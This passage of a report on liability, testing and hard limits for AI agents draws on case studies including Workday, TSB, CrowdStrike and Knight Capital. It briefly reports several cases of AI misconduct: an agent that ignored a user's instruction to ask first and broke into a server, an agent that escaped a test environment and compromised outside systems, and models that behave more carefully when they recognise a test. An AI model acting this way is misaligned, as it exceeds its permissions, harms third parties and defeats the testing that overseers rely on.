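- The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and to avoid illegal or harmful acts. It could also have disclosed remaining weaknesses, such as how reliably the model asks for confirmation.
- The tool provider's software worked correctly, because it carried out the actions the agent selected. The provider might still have been careless if, for example, the agent had used a website that was known to be harmful and the tool could have blocked it.
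- Y could have tested whether the agent obeyed instructions and whether it tended to take unsafe steps, added safeguards if the results were poor, and given users a way to oversee it. It did warn them, but only in general terms.
- Alice would have to meet the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had already told the agent to ask first, and requiring her to watch it constantly would remove much of the reason for having it.
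- Z might have to guard against agents in particular, for instance with the puzzles websites use to keep automated visitors out. If its security had been poor, a court could reduce its damages, and its customers might have a claim against it.

The customers themselves had only chosen where to store their files, so they probably owed nobody a duty.

Claimants must then show that a particular failing caused the break-in. They would struggle to do so against Alice, because the agent apparently understood her instruction and disregarded it, so better wording would probably have made no difference. This conclusion relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it made its decision. A claim against Y or the model developer would require separating the effects of training, system design and instructions, using technical records that may be secret and expensive to analyse. Claimants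 could avoid much of this work by arguing that Y should have built an approval step the agent could not bypass, because that step would have stopped the agent whatever its reasons.

Remoteness raises much the same question for every defendant. The working group thought a court might find the loss unforeseeable because breaking into a server is an extraordinary way to book a class. But if only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, as in *Hughes*, leaked data and financial loss are fairly ordinary risks of an agent that handles card details online. Real events have also made it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* discusses an OpenAI agent that got out of a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A court might still think a booking assistant different, because the OpenAI agent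 was taking part in a cybersecurity test.

The invented case has no business deployer, because the working group decided to treat Alice as a user. If her employer had instead provided the agent so that staff could book training courses, the employer would have chosen the task, set the agent's permissions and decided which actions needed approval. IMDA's paper lists errors a deployer can make, including deploying an agent for the wrong use and failing to monitor or test it periodically. The employer would therefore bear more responsibility than Alice, even though, like Alice, it could not change the model.

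### What contracts and disclaimers can shift

Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) advises employers that buy recruitment software to review their suppliers' promises about bias testing, their own audit rights, and any indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses). *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says that contracts will be the most important legal framework for AI liability in most commercial settings.

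Under the doctrine of privity, however, a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. Y's terms may make Alice responsible for the agent as between her and Y, but Z and its customers never agreed to those terms and do not lose a claim against Y because of them. IMDA's working group thought a disclaimer might still affect whether Y owed a duty, or how far that duty extended. That view is easier to accept in a dispute with Alice, who agreed to the terms, than in one with third parties who never saw them.

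Some laws, such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, also limit disclaimers. Without limits, every company in the chain could warn that agents are unpredictable and pass the risk down until it reached the consumer. The working group left open how far disclaimers should go, but said that in the meantime companies should explain an agent's limitations in language users understand and not overstate its reliability.

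A deployer may also have to compensate an injured customer but be unable to recover the money from the supplier whose software failed, because the deployer accepted a contract that prevents it.

The deployer may also be bound by bad contracts its software makes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine lost access to outside market prices because it had failed to update security credentials. A trading company's algorithm then sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The court held the trades binding because the algorithm's programmer had not known of any mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognized the price as an error. IMDA's paper points out that the majority's approach may not work for agents, which can make choices their programmers never considered.

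### Autonomy and the developer's share

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. This makes sense because an agent that chooses its own steps leaves fewer decisions by customers between the developer's work and the harm.

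But greater autonomy does not release the deployer from responsibility. In discussing liability for autonomous acts, the Taskforce refers to "a developer and/or deployer". It also said that much would depend on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have supervised it, and supervision is usually the deployer's job.

The Taskforce took a different view of misuse. It thought developers and deployers were unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. Alice's agent raises the question of autonomy, since nobody told it to break in.

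A deployer that was partly to blame for its own loss may recover less from its supplier. The Taskforce's examples of contributory negligence include ignoring a system's warnings and failing to intervene when errors first appear.

### Duties that outsourcing does not remove

Some duties stay with the organization that owes them even if it delegates the work. In one of the Taskforce's examples, an NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals in England, uses another company's AI diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman, the Trust could be liable if a fault in the tool harmed a patient, even if the Trust had taken all reasonable steps. It could then claim a contribution from the developer, subject to their contract. Such duties are rare, but another of the Taskforce's examples, according to Mishcon de Reya, is an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

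More often, the outsourcing organization must take reasonable care in supervising its supplier. British bank regulation makes this explicit. Under a regime introduced in 2016, firms must make a senior manager responsible for meeting the outsourcing rules, according to the Bank of England. At TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, chief information officer Carlos Abarca shared that responsibility with another manager. Abarca was in charge of the bank's relationship with SABIS, the company building and operating its new computer platform. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, and Abarca had previously run SABIS's Spanish business.

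TSB moved to the platform in April 2018, and many customers had trouble using their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out the regulator's findings against Abarca. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. The letter relied partly on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which had not yet arrived. The regulator found that these assurances were to some extent "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca told colleagues they could rely on the letter, but he had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically. He also had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had already gone live.

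The regulator concluded that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps. It found that the failure was not excused by the suppliers' contracts meeting the regulator's outsourcing rules, or by SABIS being part of the same group as TSB. It fined Abarca £81,620, reduced by 30 per cent from £116,600 for settling. TSB had already paid the regulator £18.9 million for managing the outsourcing poorly.

Although the decision applies special rules for banks, its reasoning is useful to any deployer. When a supplier says an agent is ready, the deployer should ask which tests the supplier has finished, what the results were and what remains to be done. It should ask again if early uses go badly.

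### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used applicant-screening software from Workday, an American supplier. Every application was rejected, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

American statutes against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" has its traditional legal meaning here, a person or company acting on another's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed claims of disparate impact to proceed, meaning claims that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" when it recommended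 some candidates and rejected others.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" being challenged. An agent in the legal sense must be subject to its principal's control, which is difficult to establish if employers cannot see how the software ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that employers retain enough control because they can switch off features, audit results, override decisions or end the contract. Chang would not count companies as agents if they supply only a tool, such as a database without any scoring. The distinction is sensible, but many products will fall between the two.

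The case is still far from a decision on whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants can choose to join. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' amended claims, including one that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday said the claims were false and that its software considers only job qualifications. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in July a judge refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal.

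More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that on 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve it and to refuse the plaintiffs permission to represent much larger classes. Workday argued that each customer decides which features to use and how to configure them. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

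A win for the plaintiffs would not protect deployers. Fellows expects employers to remain likely targets because they make most hiring decisions. A win also would not establish how much care a supplier must take, since disparate impact claims do not depend on carelessness.

### When everyone took care

IMDA's working group recognized that the break-in could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and its customers would then bear their own losses, whereas strict liability could let them recover. The law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), for example, a reservoir's owner was liable without proof of negligence after its water flooded a neighbouring mine. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, but others hesitated to call agents dangerous in that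 sense.

One approach would make the developer, system provider and deployer jointly liable. An injured person could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. The main advantage is that victims could seek compensation without having to work out which company's training, design or settings had failed. Companies would also have a reason to improve safeguards and restrict what their agents can do.

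Opponents of strict liability fear that it would be open-ended. A faulty appliance usually harms the people near it, whereas an agent's actions can spread through many systems. Companies might therefore withdraw from useful markets because they could not estimate their exposure. Users might also become careless if someone else always paid. The objection that strict liability gives no credit for careful testing is less persuasive, because a careful company should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often. It would still have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could prevent, but supporters consider this fair because the company chose to use a system it knew to be unpredictable.

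Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, opposes an entirely new liability regime. He argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that courts already deal with uncertain causation in medical cases. He favors targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. IMDA's working group discussed other compromises, including strict liability only for high-risk uses, caps on damages, and legal presumptions that make fault easier to prove. Capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses would do more to ease worries about open-ended liability than to help victims, some of whom would still not be fully compensated.

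### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI. The revised rules apply to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person can claim from the manufacturer for injury, damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data without proving carelessness, but must still prove that a defect caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume the defect or the causal link.

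Only individuals can claim under the Directive. It does not cover property or data used exclusively for professional purposes, and purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. It focuses on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a business that only uses an agent is generally not covered. However, a business that substantially modifies an agent and then puts it into service can count as its manufacturer.

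In the invented case, Z could not claim because it is a company, and the identity-theft victims probably could not because their losses were purely financial. Job applicants like Mobley would have to rely on discrimination law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but dropped it.

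## Testing before release

TSB spent more than two years preparing to move its customers to a new computer platform, and was still testing the platform the day before its board approved the move in April 2018. In notices issued against the bank in December 2022, two regulators explained how so much testing missed a fault that cut customers off from their accounts.

### TSB's new banking platform

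TSB had once belonged to Lloyds and still used its computer systems. TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted the bank to move to a version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017, and TSB planned backwards from that date. In September 2017, TSB accepted that it would be late. Nine days later, before finishing a new plan, it announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018.

An outside consultancy had just looked at how quickly the platform was passing user acceptance tests, in which people try out ordinary banking tasks. It estimated that, at the pace of the previous five months, a reduced set of 38,848 tests would take until the end of February and the full set until May. TSB's new plan scheduled almost all of a slightly larger reduced set to be finished by Christmas, but the tests ran into April. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms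 treat their customers, found that the plan contained no analysis of why its assumptions were reasonable.

Because of the delay, TSB ran functional tests, which check whether features work, at the same time as non-functional tests, which check such things as how many people can log in at once. It had planned to finish the functional tests first. Running both together is risky because a change made to fix one problem can invalidate a test that another part of the system has already passed. Some non-functional tests also failed only because the features they needed were unfinished, and staff had to run them again. TSB had planned a separate phase of regression testing, which repeats earlier tests once the code has settled, but it ran out of time and relied on checks scattered through its other work.

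The most damaging omission was TSB's failure to test its two data centres together, although they were supposed to share customers. TSB had no separate copy of the platform to test on, so it had to use equipment that was already serving the public. Its contract with its supplier, SABIS, had envisaged a separate copy, and its internal auditors had warned about the lack of one in August 2017. Testing both centres together would have put cash machines out of action for three or four hours. TSB first decided to do it anyway, then accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one.

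TSB tested only one of its two data centres because it reasoned that if one could carry the load, two would manage easily. That was sensible about capacity, but testing one centre could not show whether the two worked together. After the launch, the system sometimes sent a customer who had logged in at one centre to the other, which had no record of the login and returned an error. The FCA thought a test of both centres would probably have found the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority said, more cautiously, that TSB had lost an opportunity to identify some of the errors.

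### How TSB certified that it was ready

TSB had an elaborate system for deciding whether to go ahead. The head of each business function had to attest in writing that their area was ready. But from February 2018, the heads relied on the IT function to confirm which non-functional tests the platform had passed.

The IT function sent out its 65-page final report on the afternoon of 17 April. The report disclosed that the tests had used one data centre, but presented this as good news because live performance was "expected to be better than under test conditions". The business heads completed their attestations using a two-page summary, sent at 5.19 p.m., which did not draw attention to this point. The next day the board considered a 972-page memo, with four attestations still to come. The bank's risk oversight team had stopped raising new actions on 8 April because executives did not want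 to distract staff from getting ready.

The IT staff regarded the decision to test only one centre as purely technical, so nobody recorded it or referred it to the committee responsible for testing. The FCA's main criticism was that TSB had therefore never identified the risk or considered how to reduce it. By Hand's reasoning, a few hours without cash machines was clearly a small burden compared with the possibility of failed banking services for 5.2 million customers. This was especially true because TSB moved almost everyone in a single weekend, and returning to Lloyds' platform afterwards was practically impossible.

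On the first Monday, about 90 per cent of attempts to log in to TSB's internet banking failed, as did 59 per cent of attempted internet payments. Customers turned to the telephone lines and branches, which also had faults. TSB received 225,492 complaints over the following year, paid £32.7 million in redress and did not return to normal until December 2018.

The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the two fines would have totalled £69.5 million without a discount for settling. Because TSB settled, no tribunal examined the regulators' reasoning. Still, the FCA's view of the missing test would be useful to a claimant in negligence, since it addresses both breach and causation.

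### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small data file that crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at about 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the affected machines had already received it, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the computer. The company updates the software in two ways, with new versions of the program and with data files that contain patterns to look for.

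CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern introduced in February 2024, which had 21 fields although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. During testing, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The automated tests consisted of twelve fixed cases chosen to represent normal use. The first files sent to customers, in March and April, also used the wildcard. The July file had a specific pattern in the 21st field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

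CrowdStrike checked the file before release with a separate program called a validator. The file passed because the validator was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike said it had relied on the validator, on testing before the March release and on the success of the earlier files. None of this involved running the new file in the program that had to read it.

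CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose which of their machines to update. The Stack reported that the data files did not go through these stages, and CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis concluded that they should. The company now tries each file on a small group first, then sends it to successively larger groups, waiting between groups to see whether anything goes wrong. If something does, the company can withdraw the file while most machines are still unaffected.

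CrowdStrike emphasized that the file was configuration data, not code, which may partly explain why it got less testing. Deployers of agents could easily make the same distinction. Rewriting an agent's standing instructions or connecting it to a new tool can change what it does for every customer at once, even though neither may feel like releasing software.

### Delta's claim of gross negligence

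Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights after the crash, sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta limits any damages to a few million dollars. Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, which means a failure to take even slight care, so Delta needs to prove gross negligence to recover more.

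In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed this claim to proceed. She noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. As in *Bauserman*, the court assumed the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or even careless.

The root-cause analysis supports Delta's allegation, since the fault would have crashed a test machine just as it crashed customers' machines. But the absence of even "slight" care may be hard to prove. CrowdStrike had a validator, had tested the new type of pattern and had released four files without trouble, and a jury could decide that this was inadequate care but still some care. CrowdStrike also blames Delta for recovering more slowly than other airlines. The US government's investigation into Delta's handling of the disruption ended in June 2026,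 according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, but that does not settle who should pay for the disruption.

### Why one successful test says little about an agent

The file that triggered CrowdStrike's fault would have crashed the same program every time, so one run of the right test would have been enough to find the fault. Ordinary software mostly behaves this consistently, although faults that depend on timing or heavy use, such as TSB's, can come and go.

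An agent built on a language model may handle the same request differently each time. The model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a small difference early on can lead to a different plan, tool and result. A deployer can reduce the randomness, but some variation usually remains. Slight changes in how a customer words a request can also change what the agent does.

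*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four, with each group testing the same skill using different details. They put every question to each model six times, then calculated how often the model would answer correctly on one try, on at least one of four tries, and on all four. Their strictest measure required sixteen correct answers, four for each question in a group.

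| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top two models have almost equal scores in the first column. Sol answered slightly more of the questions correctly at least once, but Astra was more consistent. Nearly all of Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong every time. A deployer can find such an error by running the right task once, but an occasional error may take many runs to appear. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall on the strictest measure came from consistent errors and half from occasional ones.

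Passing one question was also weak evidence that a model would pass the other three in its group. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. Testing an agent on one wording of a refund request is therefore a poor way to predict how it will handle other wordings.

These error rates are probably higher than a deployer would see in routine office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. But they tested models on single questions without tools, and an agent that takes many steps has more chances to go wrong. If it performs each of 20 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete the whole task about 82 per cent of the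 time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Testers also have to check how an agent got its result. In the IMDA working group's hypothetical case, Alice's assistant broke into a server to book a class. If testers had checked only whether she got a place, they would have counted that as a success.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

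(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers commonly look for the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of tasks has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300. If the deployer then gives it 10,000 tasks a day, it may fail 100 times a day. The agent could be far better than that, but 300 runs are too few to show it. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of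 runs, and the deployer needs about 47,000 runs.

Whether reasonable care requires 30,000 runs depends on what they cost and how much harm a failure could do. If each run costs 10 cents and a computer can check the result, the runs cost $3,000, which is little for a company whose agent issues thousands of refunds a day. If a person has to spend five minutes checking each result, the checking takes 2,500 hours. A deployer might then reasonably do fewer runs and have staff approve the larger refunds. For an agent that could delete a company's records, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high, which is another reason to withhold permission to delete them.

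### When the rule of three fails

The calculation assumes the test tasks resemble the real ones. CrowdStrike's twelve cases did not, because all used a wildcard in the field that mattered, and running them another thousand times would not have exposed the fault. A company testing a customer-service agent might make a similar mistake by using tidy requests written by its own staff. Real customers leave things out, change their minds and attach the wrong document. Some try to trick the agent, and they will repeat whatever works, so a weakness that is rare in testing can become common in use. It is better to start with a random sample of past requests and add deliberately difficult cases. The deployer should count the difficult cases separately, since their share of the test does not reflect how often such requests arrive.

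The runs also have to be independent. Running ten tasks thirty times each produces 300 runs, but they provide evidence about only ten tasks. An agent that handles those ten perfectly may fail every time on an eleventh, as Astra did on the few questions it could not answer. Testing 300 different tasks gives a much better estimate of the overall failure rate. Repeating a task is useful for checking whether the agent is consistent on work that matters a great deal.

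A clean test record applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the deployer finds a failure on run 250, corrects the instructions and completes the remaining 50 runs, it has 50 clean runs of the new version. It also has to start counting again when the model changes, so it should ask its supplier for notice beforehand. TSB's planned regression phase was based on the same principle, that code added later can break something that worked before.

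Test results are also less reliable if the person or program checking the runs misses failures. If the checker detects only half of them, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 2 per cent. Deployers can estimate how many failures the checker misses by planting known errors among the results.

The hardest problem to detect is an agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to do this. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it identified the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, but on the road the cars emitted many times the legal limit. Language models can do this without being programmed to. They sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and may then act more carefully than they otherwise would. Repeating the test does not help, because it only measures the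 careful behaviour more precisely.

Deployers can make tests harder for an agent to recognize by using real past requests and realistic copies of their own systems. The copies should have no connection to outside systems, since agents under test have damaged other organizations' systems. Deployers can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with a sample of its live work. If it asks for confirmation in 95 per cent of risky test cases but only 60 per cent of similar live ones, the test results are a poor guide to its live behaviour.

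### Staged rollout for agents

A staged rollout avoids some of the problems of pre-release testing, because the agent does real tasks for its first users. It also limits the damage if the tests missed something. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty 2024 update to 1 per cent of machines first, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes.

Agents usually fail less conspicuously than conventional software, so the first stage of a gradual release has to last longer. Suppose a deployer gives an agent 1 per cent of its 10,000 daily tasks, or 100 a day. If the agent fails once in every thousand tasks, the first failure will take ten days to appear on average. By the rule of three, the deployer would need 3,000 tasks without a failure, or 30 days' work, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a thousand. If a company gives the agent all its tasks after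 a weekend without failures, it knows only that the agent does not fail very often.

The early stages also have to include the difficult work. Before its main migration, TSB had moved some services to its new platform, including cash machines and its public website, and was reassured by how they ran. The FCA noted that these services were technically simpler than the ones still to come. Someone must also confirm that the software in each stage has been installed on the right machines, which nobody did when the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software in 2012.

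A staged rollout is not always possible. TSB believed that splitting its customers between two banks' platforms would be difficult and costly, and would stop them from seeing all their accounts together. The harder a change is to stage or reverse, the more a reasonable deployer should do beforehand. TSB could neither stage its change nor reverse it, but still went ahead without testing the two data centres together.

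The people in the first stage of a release are real customers, and the deployer owes them the same care as everyone else. It can start with tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, such as issuing too small a refund, and keep staff available to correct them.

### The FCA's guidance on AI

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. It draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and on programmes in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it covers three main areas: the treatment of consumers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something goes wrong.

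The FCA has long said that it will not write special rules for AI, and the guidance is meant to help firms apply the existing ones. Those include the two principles that TSB broke, which require a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence and to take reasonable care in organizing its affairs. The TSB notice is therefore still a useful guide to what the regulator considers poor testing. In it, the FCA said that the test environment should have simulated live conditions "as closely as possible", and criticized the bank for dropping a test without assessing the risk. A bank that tested an agent on simplified accounts, or cancelled its repeated runs to meet a launch date, could be criticized on the same grounds.

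Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to be ready with evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. A useful testing record would include how the firm chose the tasks, how many times it ran them, every failure and what the firm changed afterwards. It should also list which planned tests the firm left out, who agreed to leave them out and why. TSB did not record its most important testing decision, although it had thousands of pages about its testing.

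More evidence should come from AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms test their systems in real conditions. The FCA originally planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. QA Financial (2026) reported that the latest group, which Barclays, UBS and Lloyds have joined, began in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year. The FCA expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

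## Setting hard limits and the means to stop the system

An agent that passes every test may still fail occasionally, so a deployer also has to limit the damage a failure can do. A hard limit is a restriction that software outside the agent enforces and the agent cannot override, such as a spending cap or a withheld permission. A stop control is a tested way to halt a system quickly, by hand or automatically. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lacked adequate hard limits and stop controls for the program that sent its orders to market. In August 2012 it lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading.

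### Knight Capital's order router

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used an automated router called SMARS, which divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

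The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The old function could still run, but it no longer stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled.

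Knight's programmers also reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, beginning on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages gave little protection because the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August.

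At about 8.01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

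Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

The defective code processed 212 customer orders and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

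### The controls Knight lacked

Knight checked orders before they reached the router. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected that limit to any control that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

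These are the main gaps that the SEC identified:

| Missing control | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second person's check of new installations | Nobody noticed that one server still had the old code |
| A requirement to retest unused code after changing it | Power Peg remained available without a working counter |
| A procedure for acting on the router's error messages | 97 warning emails had no effect |
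| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | The router sent millions of orders to fill 212 |
| A way to halt the router when it behaved abnormally | It kept trading while staff looked for the cause |
| A firm-wide financial limit that automatically blocked orders | Positions grew to billions of dollars |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Staff attempted repairs in a live market and spread the fault |
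| Reviews that considered how the router might malfunction | Knight mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked |

The SEC also found that Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and that its chief executive's certification was defective. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, but not that it complied.

The first three controls in the table might have prevented this particular accident. Comparing outgoing with incoming orders, or setting a firm-wide limit, would have reduced the loss from almost any fault that made the router trade too much. The limit had to apply to the total because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares each, and a cap on order size would have let nearly all of them through.

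### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC's requirement that brokers with direct market access keep "reasonably designed" controls comes from Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), lists what the controls should be designed to do. Among other things, they should:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
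- reject orders of an abnormal price or size, or that appear to be duplicates, looking at each order and at activity over a short period;
- restrict access to the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has approved;
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of completed trades.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". It may let a customer that is also a registered broker operate some of the other controls, after careful checks and under a written contract, but it remains responsible for the whole system. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

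Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule. It agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC considered the firm's later repairs when accepting the settlement. In the SEC's announcement of the penalty, Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, said brokers should ask of each component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

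Deployers outside finance can learn from two features of the rule. The limits must reject an order before it reaches the market, so reporting a breach is not enough. The organization accountable for the system must also control the limits itself. A company that relies on its agent's developer to prevent overspending lacks that control if the developer can change or remove the safeguard.

### Was a second check worth its cost?

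The Hand formula can be used to examine the most obvious omission, the second technician's check. Suppose that having a second person check every installation cost $100,000 a year. Dividing that by Knight's loss gives the break-even point:

100,000 ÷ 460,000,000 = 1 ÷ 4,600

On these figures, Knight should have paid for the check if it would have cut the yearly chance of such a loss by more than about 1 in 4,600.

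The $460 million was Knight's own loss. Hand's calculation in *Carroll Towing* also concerned how a company had looked after its own property, the *Anna C*. But an investor suing Knight for negligence could rely only on the harm Knight risked causing others, which is harder to measure. The SEC noted that some investors got worse prices because of Knight's trades and others got better ones.

Choosing the probability is harder. Anyone who knows about the missed server will struggle to imagine how unlikely the accident seemed the week before. The SEC's order says that a "simple double-check" could have averted the accident. That is true, but Knight could have spent $100,000 on many other simple checks, most of which would have prevented nothing that year.

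A fairer estimate would start with what Knight could have known in July 2012. Suppose, for illustration, that Knight updated all eight servers 50 times a year, making 400 installations, and that technicians missed one in a thousand. They would miss an average of 0.4 installations a year. If the second person caught nine out of ten of those misses, the check would prevent 0.36 a year.

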